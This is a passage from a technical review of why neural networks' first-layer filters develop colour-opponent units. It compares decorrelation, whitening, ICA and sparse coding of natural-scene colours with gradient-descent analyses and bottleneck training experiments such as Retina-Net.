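| Natural scenes | 0.99 | 0.94 |
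| Random, independent at each wavelength | 0.91 | 0 |

The spectra of natural scenes alone produce about as much correlation between colour channels as the overlap between the sensors' sensitivities alone does. Natural spectra are fairly smooth, so a surface that reflects a lot of light at one wavelength usually reflects a lot at neighbouring wavelengths too. RGB channels should therefore be correlated even in a camera whose sensors barely overlap.

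Ruderman and colleagues also analysed patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which have 27 values each. Each of the 27 principal components varied along just one of the three colour axes, so none contained intermediate colours such as orange or purple. All three axes had the same series of spatial patterns, from coarse to fine. To this extent, colour and spatial pattern are separate sources of variation. But these components are smooth waves that fill the whole patch, unlike the local coloured edges found in AlexNet.

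The results come from a narrow range of scenes, which include foliage but no blue sky. The axes also depend on giving the three logarithmic cone signals equal scales. Ruderman and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend orthogonal decorrelation as a model of any stage of vision.

### Whitening and its free rotation

PCA removes the correlations but leaves the variances very unequal. Whitening, also called sphering, goes further and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. If E is the matrix whose columns are the principal components and Λ contains their variances, the whitening matrix is

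W = Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ

In the worked example, equalising the variances multiplies brightness by 1/√2.834 ≈ 0.59, red against blue by 1/√0.150 ≈ 2.6, and green against magenta by 1/√0.016 ≈ 7.9. This amplifies green–magenta differences about 13 times as much as brightness. If equalising variance were the goal, two out of three units would carry colour, even though colour makes up only 5.5% of the original variance.

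The amplification applies to noise too. Suppose each channel contains independent noise with a variance of 0.005, already included in the totals above. The noise has the same variance along every axis, so it makes up 0.2% of the variance along the brightness axis but 31% along the green–magenta axis, where the gain is 7.9. Barlow had assumed noiseless channels. In *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, Virgili and Marre (2025) warn against reducing efficient coding, the modern form of Barlow's idea, to decorrelation. They cite Atick and Redlich (1992), who argued that complete decorrelation in the retina is not always optimal when the receptors are noisy.

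Whitening also leaves the choice of output axes open. Whitened outputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so their covariance is the identity matrix I. Multiplying them by any orthogonal matrix Q gives the covariance QIQᵀ = I, so they remain white, and correlations alone can't favour one set of axes over another. This is true even if the principal components are unique.

One alternative, usually called symmetric or zero-phase whitening, uses W = E Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ. It keeps the outputs as close as possible to the original channels. The two methods give very different units for the same covariance:

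| Unit | Weights along the principal components | Weights for symmetric whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.34, 0.35, 0.34) | (2.87, −2.47, 0.29) |
| 2 | (1.83, 0, −1.83) | (−2.47, 5.37, −2.47) |
| 3 | (−3.32, 6.40, −3.32) | (0.29, −2.47, 2.87) |

The symmetric version has no brightness unit. Its three units mainly oppose red to green, green to magenta, and blue to green. Both sets of units remove all the correlation, so decorrelation alone does not imply that a network must learn the particular colours in either set.

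### Independent component analysis

Choosing among the rotations requires statistics beyond correlation. Uncorrelated signals can still depend on one another. Ruderman and colleagues note that all three of their axes tend to show large changes at object borders. The direction of the brightness change does not predict whether the colour will shift towards yellow or blue, so the correlation is zero. But a large change on one axis makes a large change on the others more likely.

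Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for outputs that are as statistically independent as possible. It works because real data do not follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. If the whitened data did, every rotation would give independent outputs, and ICA could not single one out.

Excess kurtosis is a common measure of that departure. It is the average fourth power of a centred signal divided by the square of its variance, minus 3, which gives 0 for a Gaussian. High values indicate a sparse signal, one that is usually near zero and occasionally large. For example, a signal that is 0 in 90% of cases, +1 in 5% and −1 in 5% has a variance of 0.1 and an excess kurtosis of 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7.

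Lee and colleagues applied ICA to 7 × 7 pixel patches from eight outdoor images taken around Bristol. They converted each pixel's spectrum into three cone responses, so each patch x had 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values. ICA models each patch as x = As, where the columns of A are basis functions and s holds the amount of each one. The filters W = A⁻¹ recover those amounts from a patch.

The 147 basis functions included uniform colours, oriented light–dark edges and coloured edges. Most of the chromatic ones were opponent, especially those that contributed most. Many ran from light blue to dark yellow, others from blue to orange or from bluish green to orange. These directions lie between the PCA axes. The basis functions were also strongly opponent with non-overlapping receptors, and they remained opponent when the receptors' sensitivities were narrower and further apart.

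ICA also produced a better code than PCA:

| Measure | Raw cone signals | PCA | ICA | ICA, non-overlapping receptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per pixel | 7.50 | 4.46 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| Average excess kurtosis | 0.4 | 6.6 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| Mutual information between pairs | 0.1522 | 0.0123 | 0.0096 | 0.0102 |

Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one output from another. PCA had already removed most of it, but the ICA outputs were much sparser than the PCA outputs and took fewer than half as many bits to encode. The sparseness resulted from seeking independence; Lee and colleagues did not build it into the method.

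This is better evidence for the redundancy account than PCA on single pixels. A patch filter can have mixed signs because it opposes positions, as a grey edge filter does, so decorrelation alone does not force coloured edges to appear. The filters also broadly resemble those in AlexNet's first layer, though they were learned without labels. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work on ordinary RGB images gave qualitatively similar basis functions, which makes the comparison with networks more reasonable.

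The pictures show different things, however. Lee and colleagues display the basis functions in A, whereas a network's first-layer weights are filters, like the rows of W, and they say that the difference is not negligible for colour. It can be large enough that an opponent filter has a non-opponent basis function. In symmetric whitening, for example, the red filter is (2.87, −2.47, 0.29), but the corresponding basis function, from the inverse matrix, is (0.76, 0.53, 0.38), which has no negative weights.

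### Sparse coding and the unique hues

Sparse coding, a close relative of ICA, describes each data point with as few active basis vectors as possible. The full set can contain more vectors than the data have dimensions. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) applied sparse coding to single pixels to see whether colour statistics alone, without edges or textures, favour particular hues.

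They assembled 503 calibrated images, totalling over 225 million pixels, from five collections made in Japan, Spain, Israel, Portugal, the United States and Australia, including the 12 scenes from Ruderman and colleagues. They removed images with man-made objects because people choose the colours of such objects, which would introduce the human biases that the study was meant to explain. They also left out another large collection because its principal components were substantially different, which they say needs further study.

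For most of the images, they converted each cone's light absorption v into a response r = 1 − exp(−v/⟨v⟩), where ⟨v⟩ is the average for that cone type in the image. (The Japanese collection already came with a similar conversion.) This compresses high values and adjusts for the overall level of light. PCA then gave almost the same three axes as in the foliage study, and the variance on the first was more than ten times that on the second. After whitening, the axes had very different excess kurtosis:

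| Axis | All images | Range across the five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Achromatic, L + M + S | −0.60 | −0.88 to −0.36 |
| Blue–yellow, 2S − (L + M) | 4.30 | 1.49 to 6.66 |
| Red–green, L − M | 27.03 | 4.31 to 27.04 |

Extreme brightness values are slightly rarer than a Gaussian with the same variance would predict, while extreme colour values are much more common. Most pixels are close to grey, but more are strongly saturated than the Gaussian would predict. These extremes occur more often in the reddish direction of the L − M axis than in the opposite direction, and more often in the yellowish direction of the other chromatic axis than in the bluish one.

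Because of this asymmetry, Belsten and colleagues gave each direction its own basis vector and did not allow negative coefficients. For a whitened pixel x, basis vectors a_i of length 1 and coefficients s_i, they minimised

E = ½ ‖x − Σ a_i s_i‖² + λ Σ s_i, with every s_i ≥ 0

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the pixel. The second penalises the total of the coefficients, and λ sets the balance between the two. The coefficients are like the lengths of steps along the basis vectors from grey to the pixel's colour, so the second term penalises the length of the route. For each pixel, the algorithm finds the best coefficients, then adjusts the basis vectors slightly to reduce the average E.

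Three dimensions need at least four vectors when the coefficients cannot be negative. Belsten and colleagues tried every number from four to eight:

| Vectors | Directions after training |
|---|---|
| 4 | Red, yellow-green, and a black and a white that both tilt towards blue |
| 5 | Red, yellow-green, blue, black, white |
| 6 | Red, green, blue, yellow, black, white |
| 7 | Red, green, blue, yellow, white, brown, dark blue or purple |
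| 8 | Red, green, blue, yellow, white, black, brown, violet |

With six basis vectors, the four chromatic ones lie close to the unique hues that Hering proposed. Training on each of the five collections separately produced the same general arrangement, and changing λ did not alter the basis vectors much.

Belsten and colleagues also compared the six learned vectors with two alternatives that kept black and white, one aligned with the cone-opponent axes and the other with teal, lime, orange and purple. The learned vectors gave lower error and shorter routes, and rotating them in the chromatic plane increased E. This confirms that training found a good minimum, though vectors trained to minimise E ought to beat others on E. It is more surprising that they broadly match the unique hues. People differ considerably in which colours they pick as unique hues, though, and Belsten and colleagues claim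 only a broad geometric match.

### Why opposite colours exclude each other

In the six-vector model, red and green coefficients are almost never active together, and the same is true of blue and yellow and of black and white. The formula for E does not require this exclusion. The opposite vectors also do not lie on straight lines through grey, so the exclusion does not arise simply because one is the negative of the other.

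In an example with made-up angles, red lies at 0 degrees in the chromatic plane, yellow at 75 and green at 150. Red and green together can exactly reproduce a colour at 75 degrees with length 1, but each requires a coefficient of 1/(2 cos 75°) ≈ 1.93, for a total of 3.86. Yellow alone reproduces it with a coefficient of 1, so the penalty on the total favours yellow and leaves red and green at zero.

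Belsten and colleagues compared this with linear projection followed by rectification, in which each unit's response is

s_i = max(0, a_iᵀx)

In the example, the yellow unit would respond with 1 and the red and green units with cos 75° ≈ 0.26 each. With the learned vectors, red and green responses also overlapped in one part of the chromatic plane, and blue and yellow responses in another. Elsewhere, only one unit responded, so many different colours gave identical outputs. Raising the threshold would reduce the overlap but give even more colours identical outputs.

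A rectified projection is what a ReLU unit in a network's first layer computes, apart from the bias. Two units with exactly reversed weights and no bias never respond together, but units with merely roughly opposite preferences can. In the sparse coding model, the units settle on their coefficients through repeated interactions: a unit inhibits others with similar basis vectors and excites those with opposing ones, while the sparsity penalty keeps opposites from staying active together. A single feedforward layer has no such process. (Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting networks, also penalise activity but usually compute their coefficients in one pass.)

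The number of vectors is also a choice. Belsten and colleagues single out six because the result matches the unique hues, and because only this model divides neatly into three exclusive pairs. With four vectors there are no such pairs, with five only black and white form one, and with seven white excludes both black and brown. But E does not include neat pairing, so the statistics alone do not determine that there should be six vectors. The hues are evidence that natural colours have preferred directions beyond those found by PCA, but they do not show that every efficient code must use exactly those four.

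The model also ignores spatial structure. It treats each pixel as a separate sample, so scrambling the pixels of every image would not change the result. It therefore cannot explain why colour filters are coarse or why they form edges, while ICA on patches partly explains these properties. Belsten and colleagues suggest that earlier patch-based studies may have missed the unique hues because they mixed space and colour.

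Belsten and colleagues suggest that the extreme colours come from strongly coloured, fairly uniform things such as fruit, foliage and sky, and cite earlier findings that objects tend to be more saturated than their surroundings. If so, a method that uses no labels still finds colour directions that result from objects in the images. These directions may also help to tell objects apart, so finding them in a classifier would not show whether the redundancy account or the semantic account was right.

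PCA, ICA and sparse coding do not train a classifier. They produce opponent axes because their objectives favour uncorrelated, independent and sparse outputs, respectively. AlexNet's objective does not explicitly favour any of these properties.

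## Why training a classifier shapes the first layer this way

Gradient descent can lead a classifier's first layer to remove redundancy without any explicit reward for doing so. The method adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The speed of learning along any direction depends on how much the inputs vary along it. Correlations between the input channels therefore affect the weights even though they don't appear in the objective.

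In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) worked out this effect for a simple network and compared the result with the first layers of ordinary classifiers.

### The energy profile

Two networks may learn the same filters in a different order, or spread the same information over different filters, so comparing them filter by filter can be misleading. Chowers and Weiss instead measure how much weight a whole layer places on each principal component of the image patches it reads. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 components. If u_i is the i-th component and w_1 to w_K are the filters, then

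e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_kᵀ u_i)²

The values e_1 to e_27 make up the layer's energy profile. Chowers and Weiss compare two layers by computing the correlation between their profiles. Reordering the filters, multiplying them all by a constant, or mixing them with an orthogonal matrix does not change this correlation.

They trained VGG11, an 11-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They varied the starting weights, the number of first-layer filters and the labels, and also trained ResNet18, a network with a different design. The correlations were:

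| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Random labels and no training | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

An untrained layer has a roughly flat profile. After training, most of the weight is on patterns of intermediate fineness, with little on the coarsest and finest ones. Chowers and Weiss found similar profiles in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

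A filter's appearance is a less reliable sign of training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares an untrained network with networks trained on CIFAR-10 under four learning rules. All five, including the untrained one, had colour-opponent patches in their first-layer filters, which is less surprising given how often random weights have mixed signs.

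### Frozen filters and random labels

The profiles may be this consistent because they help with recognition. Very fine patterns are often noisy and very coarse ones depend on the lighting, so a classifier might work best if it relies mainly on those in between.

Chowers and Weiss tested this by freezing the first layer at its random starting weights and training only the layers above it, using VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, freezing made almost no difference to accuracy or error. The later layers evidently compensated, so a network can reach a similarly low error without the usual first-layer profile. Colour may still be useful to the network, because a layer of 64 random filters with 27 input values preserves most of the colour information.

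They also trained networks on random labels. Such a network can only memorise which label goes with which picture, so general features of fruit or faces don't help it. Yet its energy profile correlated at 0.90 or more with that of a network trained on the true labels.

This is strong evidence that the overall profile does not depend on the meaning of the labels. It is weaker evidence about colour, because Chowers and Weiss interpret the profile in terms of spatial fineness and do not separate the brightness components from the colour ones. A correlation of 0.90 also leaves 19% of the variation in one profile unexplained by the other, and some of that could be in the colour components.

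In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) had already proved a related result for networks of any depth. If the data are Gaussian and the starting weights favour no direction, first-layer weights learned from random labels have, on average, the same principal components as the data.

The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the sign of the red–blue component in every input leaves the data's distribution unchanged. The labels are random, so they don't depend on that sign, and the starting red–blue weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Training is therefore as likely to produce a filter with a brightness weight of a and a red–blue weight of b as one with a and −b. Over many filters and training runs, the product of the two weights averages to zero, so the weights are uncorrelated.

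Photographs are not Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found close alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and true labels. They suggest that true labels behave much like random ones here because a small patch is nearly independent of the category of the whole picture. The structure a network learns from random labels can also be useful. In one setting, a network that had first memorised 20,000 randomly labelled pictures learned the true labels of other pictures faster than a fresh network did, even after the researchers corrected for the size of its weights. In other settings, the pretrained network learned more slowly.

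### Gradient descent on correlated inputs

The simplest case is a single linear unit that predicts a number y, the label, from an input x, by minimising half the average squared error. Both have an average of zero. Let w_i be the unit's weight along principal component i, λ_i the variance of that component, and c_i its covariance with the label. Since the components are uncorrelated, the slope of the error with respect to w_i is λ_i w_i − c_i, which involves no other weight. With a step size of η, each step gives

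w_i(t + 1) = w_i(t) − η (λ_i w_i(t) − c_i)

If the weights start at zero, adding up the steps gives

w_i(t) = (1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t) × c_i / λ_i

The second factor, c_i / λ_i, is the final weight, and the first is the fraction of it that the unit has learned after t steps. This fraction rises from 0 to 1, and rises faster for components with larger variance.

Labels affect this result only through c_i. Random labels have no real covariance with the picture, but some remains by chance in a finite training set. For one example, the product of the label and component i has a standard deviation of σ√λ_i, where σ is the standard deviation of the labels. The average over N examples therefore typically differs from zero by about σ√(λ_i / N). So the typical size of c_i is proportional to √λ_i, and that of the final weight is proportional to √λ_i / λ_i = 1/√λ_i. These are whitening weights, which compensate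 for the unequal variances of the inputs even though the unit has only fitted chance patterns in the labels.

The three colour components worked out in the previous section show the order of events. With a step size of 0.1 and σ/√N set to 1, the typical sizes of the weights are:

| Steps | Brightness (variance 2.834) | Red against blue (0.150) | Green against magenta (0.016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
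| 10 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 0.59 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

The distance to the final weight shrinks to about 37% of its starting value in roughly 1/(ηλ_i) steps. This is about 3.5 steps for brightness, 67 for red against blue and 630 for green against magenta. The unit therefore learns brightness first, but the colour weights eventually become larger.

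After 100 steps, the largest weight is on the middle component. In general, the peak is near the component whose variance is 1.26/(ηt), so it moves to lower-variance components as training continues. If training stops early, whitening is only partial, and the components with the least variance, which are often mostly noise, still have little weight. This could explain why the energy profiles peak in the middle. Maennel and colleagues found the same shape in small two-layer networks trained on artificial Gaussian data, where the weight on a component first rose and then fell as its variance increased.

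If r_i is the correlation between component i and the label, then c_i = r_i σ√λ_i, and the final weight is r_i σ/√λ_i. The redundancy account concerns the effect of λ_i on this weight, and the semantic account concerns the effect of r_i. True labels also produce whitening if all the components correlate about equally well with them. If a colour component's correlation with the label were three times that of brightness, its weight would be three times as large as whitening alone would make it. This factor of three is still smaller than the 13-fold difference that the variances alone produce in the worked example.

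### From the formula to real networks

Chowers and Weiss derive a similar formula for a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer, whose output is an average over all positions in the image. With λ_i again standing for the variance, the energy profile after t steps is

e_i ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t) / √λ_i

plus a term that disappears as the starting weights approach zero. The derivation assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with each component and that different patches of an image are uncorrelated with one another.

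In a test of the first assumption, the correlations between labels and components were all close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet categories. They may still be too large to ignore. With 50,000 training images, chance produces correlations of about 0.0045, so a real correlation of 0.04 would look negligible on a graph but be about nine times as large. Even then, the profile could still arise, because whitening requires only that the correlations be similar across components.

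The second assumption is false for photographs. Chowers and Weiss found that the RGB values of pixels ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5. The proof therefore doesn't show that the formula applies to real networks, so the formula has to be judged by how well it fits them.

The formula fits the trained profiles well. With the learning rate held constant and the number of steps chosen to give the best match, the correlation between them was 0.90 for five ImageNet networks, 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and between 0.91 and 0.96 for five two-category tasks, such as telling dogs from cats. For untrained weights it was about 0.1. Adjusting the number of steps gives the formula some flexibility, but not enough to match 27 arbitrary values.

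The trained first layers also removed some redundancy between positions. The correlation between responses ten pixels apart fell to about 0.2. Random filters left this correlation almost the same as in the RGB values, while perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero.

Chowers and Weiss ran two further experiments, one changing the inputs and the other changing the labels. In the first, they stretched every patch by the same factor along a single component, which changes that component's variance but not its relation to the labels. The formula still matched the trained profile once they used the new variance.

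In the other experiment, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by the amount of energy along one component and divided them into ten equal groups, which became the new labels. When they used the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels dropped to around zero. So labels can reshape the first layer if they depend directly on the contents of small patches. The linear formula does not fully cover this case, because if positive and negative values of a component are equally common, its energy can determine the label even though the covariance c_i is zero.

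Labels can influence how the first layer treats colour in the same way. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network that learned to name objects by their colour. Its first-layer filters weighted the three input channels differently, unlike those of a network that named objects by shape. Other changes to the objective also affect the first layer. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a ResNet-34 trained only on another network's output probabilities had a correlation of 0.747 between its first-layer channels. When the training also used class labels, the correlation was 0.544, close to that of a normally trained network.

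### Brightness before colour

The formula implies that a network should learn brightness before colour, but the evidence from real networks is indirect. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that deep linear networks with wide layers learn exponentially faster along the larger principal components. They also found that ordinary convolutional classifiers learned to recognise individual pictures in much the same order as these linear networks, and that the components had the most influence early in training.

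When Hacohen and Weinshall whitened the data, different networks learned the images in less consistent orders, but some consistency remained. They suggest that the principal components control learning at first and other factors gradually take over. Their components describe whole images, so the results do not separate the brightness of a small patch from its colour. They also say that the largest of these components often correlate with the image's category, whereas Chowers and Weiss assume that the components of small patches do not. Both could be right, since the overall layout of an image is more informative about its subject than nine pixels are.

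Learning may also be less smooth than in the one-unit example. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) reports that linear convolutional networks learn the structure of their data in ordered, stage-like transitions. One could test the order for colour directly by saving a classifier's first-layer weights at regular intervals and measuring how much of them lies along the brightness axis and each colour axis.

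The colours that trained units prefer are another hint, though a weak one. After training, the units studied by Harris and colleagues tended to prefer green and magenta. This matches the worked example, where green against magenta is the component with the least variance and so gets the largest weight. But the match could easily be a coincidence, because even before training, units tend to peak at one of the six extreme RGB hues, which form only three opposite pairs.

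### How the weight is divided among filters

The energy profile gives the total weight on each component but not how the layer divides it among its filters. Two filters can place equal weight on brightness and on red against blue in very different ways:

| | First filter (red, green, blue) | Second filter (red, green, blue) | e² for brightness | e² for red against blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (0.57, 0.59, 0.57) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
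| Mixed | (0.90, 0.42, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.42, 0.90) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The separate pair has a grey filter and a clearly opponent one, while the mixed pair has an orange filter and a blue one, each with only a slight negative weight. Both pairs have the same energy profile, so the profile cannot explain why AlexNet's first layer contains grey filters and coloured filters instead of many mixtures.

The linear model predicts individual filters incorrectly. In the network Chowers and Weiss analyse, every filter has the same gradient, so training changes all of them by the same amount. If they start close to zero, they end up nearly identical. Such a layer can have a perfect whitening profile and responses that are uncorrelated between positions, even though its units all repeat the same information. Something the linear model leaves out must make the filters of real networks differ.

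A network with only one filter in its first layer can't divide the weight among several filters. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) placed a single 11 by 11 filter in front of a classifier for greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. After training, the filter had a centre of one sign and a surround of the other, with no preferred orientation. Its correlation with a standard mathematical description of this pattern was 93.67%. At least in this network, orientation appeared only in the next layer, where there were 64 filters to share the work. These became oriented edge detectors.

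The division can vary between training runs. The four networks that Li and colleagues trained had nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but matched first-layer units in two of these networks had correlations ranging from near 1 to near 0.3. Li and colleagues also predicted each unit's response from a weighted combination of units in another network. With a penalty that kept the combinations small, they needed 4.7 units on average. They conclude that small groups of units cover similar ranges of patterns in different networks, although the individual units within a group can differ. Close one-to-one matches would be rare if every mixture of filters were equally likely, so some influence must favour particular filters.

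One possible cause is the non-Gaussian structure of photographs, which independent component analysis uses to choose among whitened axes. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, point out that AlexNet's first-layer filters resemble independent components of ImageNet patches much more than principal components. They measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses in three networks during training. It began near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and then levelled off. Edge filters formed during the same period.

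A preference for high kurtosis would help separate colour from brightness. Belsten and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of −0.60 along the achromatic axis and 27.03 along the red–green axis, so two filters that each read one of these axes have an average of 13.2. If the two signals were independent and had equal variance, filters that mixed them equally would each have (−0.60 + 27.03)/4 ≈ 6.6, half as much. But Ricci and colleagues average over all filters without separating coloured ones from grey ones, and their theory covers independent component analysis, not classification. The rise in kurtosis could be a result of learning edges rather than the reason the network learns them.

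Oriented filters may develop without training on photographs. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites 1986 work by Linsker in which such filters developed from random noise, though under a different learning rule from the one used for classifiers. This suggests that the architecture contributes to orientation, but it doesn't explain the colours.

The processing after the first layer may also discourage filters that mix decorrelated channels. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) analyse a small network that squares each filter's response, or applies a ReLU to it, and averages the result over the image. When they trained it on colour photographs without labels, each filter became a wave pattern in just one of these channels: grey, red–green or blue–yellow.

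Filters that mix grey and coloured patterns can lose information when, for example, their responses are squared and averaged. Suppose one filter responds to a coarse grey wave with a response a, and another responds to a finer red–green wave with a response b. Squaring and averaging a and b gives the strength of each pattern separately. Two mixed filters would instead respond with a + b and a − b. These responses still contain all the information, but squaring and averaging them gives the same number for both filters, the total strength of the two patterns, because the product of a and b averages to zero when the waves have different spacings. Neither number shows how much of the pattern was coloured.

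AlexNet does not average over the whole image straight after its first layer, so its later layers have more chance to recover the components of a mixture. The small network's filters also filled their entire patches under simple training conditions, whereas AlexNet's edges and colour blobs are more localised.

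## Training experiments on bottlenecks, colour spaces and tasks

Researchers can use simplified models to propose reasons why training favours certain filters, but controlled experiments are better for finding out what colour opponency requires. In these experiments, researchers change the architecture, images or labels, retrain the network, and count the opponent units.

### A narrow second layer

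Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) began this line of work with greyscale images in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*. They reduced the number of units in a classifier's second layer to imitate the optic nerve, which limits how much the retina can send to the brain.

In their 2019 workshop paper, Harris and colleagues report that the early layers of the narrowed networks developed centre-surround filters, in which a central spot opposes the ring around it, and the later layers developed oriented edge filters. The order is similar in primates, which have centre-surround cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus and mostly oriented cells in the cortex. Harris and colleagues also found that when the second layer was wider, the early filters were more complex and tended to prefer particular orientations. Early units responded almost linearly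 to the image in deep networks, but not in shallow ones.

Harris and colleagues trained the same architecture on colour pictures. Their network, Retina-Net, begins with a "retina" of two convolutional layers. The first has 32 units and the second, the bottleneck, has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Up to four more convolutional layers of 32 units represent the visual cortex. The network ends with a layer of 1,024 units followed by ten outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 category. Every filter is 9 by 9, so a bottleneck unit has a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels, over half the width of a CIFAR-10 picture.

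The convolutional layers keep the picture's 32 × 32 resolution, so a bottleneck of one unit passes on 1,024 numbers, a third of the 3,072 in the colour picture. Two units pass on 2,048 numbers, and four pass on 4,096, which is more than the picture contains. Only the one-unit and two-unit bottlenecks therefore force the network to compress the picture into fewer numbers.

Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks in nine settings. In eight of these settings, they trained ten copies of each of the 30 combinations of width and depth, or 2,400 networks. They trained the other 90 on ImageNet.

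On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, nearly all units in the narrowest bottleneck were colour-opponent, and nearly all were spatially opponent. This bottleneck had one unit per network, so the result rests on 50 units. In wider bottlenecks, up to half of the units were not colour-opponent. In the layer after the bottleneck, fewer units were opponent as the bottleneck narrowed, but opponency returned one layer later. Harris and colleagues speculate that this layer merely preserves the opponent code for later layers, while its own units become tuned to particular hues.

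The last convolutional layer consistently had fewer opponent units, and the one before it had more. In the 2019 version, each added layer moved this pattern one layer further from the input. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on a layer's distance from the output than from the input.

The counting rule may account for part of the bottleneck effect, because a unit that is silent for black cannot pass the rule if responses are measured after the ReLU. The layer names in *double opponency.ipynb*, a plotting notebook from the released code, all contain "relu", which is further evidence that Harris and colleagues measured responses there.

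A one-unit bottleneck has to carry both red and cyan on a single output, so its response to black must be well above zero. A layer with 32 units can instead use a separate unit for each colour, both with no response to black, and then neither counts as opponent. Classifying the units by their values before the ReLU would show how much of the decline in wider layers comes from this split.

### Green against magenta

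Harris and colleagues grouped the bottleneck units by the colour that inhibited them most and checked which colours excited each group, because the trained units' preference for green and magenta does not show which colours oppose each other in any one unit.

The main axis ran between green and magenta, but the pairings varied with the architecture. Units excited by green and inhibited by red or magenta appeared only in shallow networks with wide bottlenecks. Deep networks had more units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green, especially behind narrow bottlenecks. In the 2019 version, Harris and colleagues described the most common opposition in the bottleneck as red–green. The green–magenta axis is therefore a tendency across many networks rather than a fixed property of trained networks.

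Narrow bottlenecks also had a simpler colour code. Most of their units preferred one of the extreme RGB hues, while some units in wide bottlenecks preferred hues between the extremes, such as orange-red or a blue close to cyan. Harris and colleagues found the same contrast when they measured how quickly the bottleneck's total response changed with hue. Between one extreme hue and the next, this rate varied almost linearly in narrow, deep networks but curved strongly in wide, shallow ones.

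### Random weights

Networks with random weights never showed opponency but, as explained earlier, this result would be inevitable if the biases started at zero. Harris and colleagues say they used Xavier initialisation for the weights but do not give the initial biases.

The result itself suggests that the biases were zero. If they had been random, with positive and negative values equally likely, about half of the first-layer units would have responded to black. About three quarters of those would have had mixed signs in their total weights, so roughly three units in eight would have counted as opponent. The calculation is harder for the deeper layers that Harris and colleagues measured, but random biases would have made many of those units respond to black too, and at least one would probably have crossed its baseline.

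Another control supports the same conclusion. Harris and colleagues drew random weights from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the filters at the same depth in a trained network. The resulting networks had some opponent units, but also unresponsive units, which the trained networks lacked. If the measurement was the same, these random networks must therefore have had some non-zero biases. The two kinds of random network probably differed in their biases as well as their weights, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the weights.

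The controls are more informative about how opponent units are arranged. Training does seem to concentrate these units in a narrow bottleneck and leave few in the layer after it, since neither kind of random network showed this pattern.

### Greyscale, rotated hues and CIELAB

Networks trained on greyscale pictures had spatially opponent units in much the same layers as networks trained on colour pictures, so spatial opponency doesn't depend on colour. The result is also a check on the automatic classification, because Lindsey and colleagues had already found centre-surround and edge filters in greyscale networks.

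In another setting, Harris and colleagues rotated the hue of every picture by 90 degrees. This changes the colours but keeps the link between hue and category, so the semantic account predicts opponent units tuned to the rotated colours. The redundancy account predicts much the same, because the colour directions with the most variance rotate too. The control therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, but it can help separate the influence of the pictures from that of the RGB format.

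The preference for orange-red moved 90 degrees to green. Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that the preference comes from the pictures rather than the RGB format. The most common preferences, green and magenta, moved to the extreme RGB hues nearest a 90-degree rotation.

A 60-degree rotation would have made a better test than the 90-degree one. The extreme hues are 60 degrees apart, so a 90-degree rotation moves green, at 120 degrees, to 210 degrees, exactly halfway between cyan and blue, and either would count as the nearest extreme. It also moves orange-red to green, which units tend to prefer anyway. A 60-degree rotation would move green exactly to cyan, and an orange at 30 degrees to a yellow-green at 90 degrees, well away from any extreme.

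Harris and colleagues also trained networks on pictures in CIELAB, a colour space with channels for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. The distribution of opponent units was nearly identical to that in the RGB networks. Most trained units responded most strongly or most weakly to green or blue. Some again preferred orange-red or a blue close to cyan, which strengthens the case that these preferences come from the pictures.

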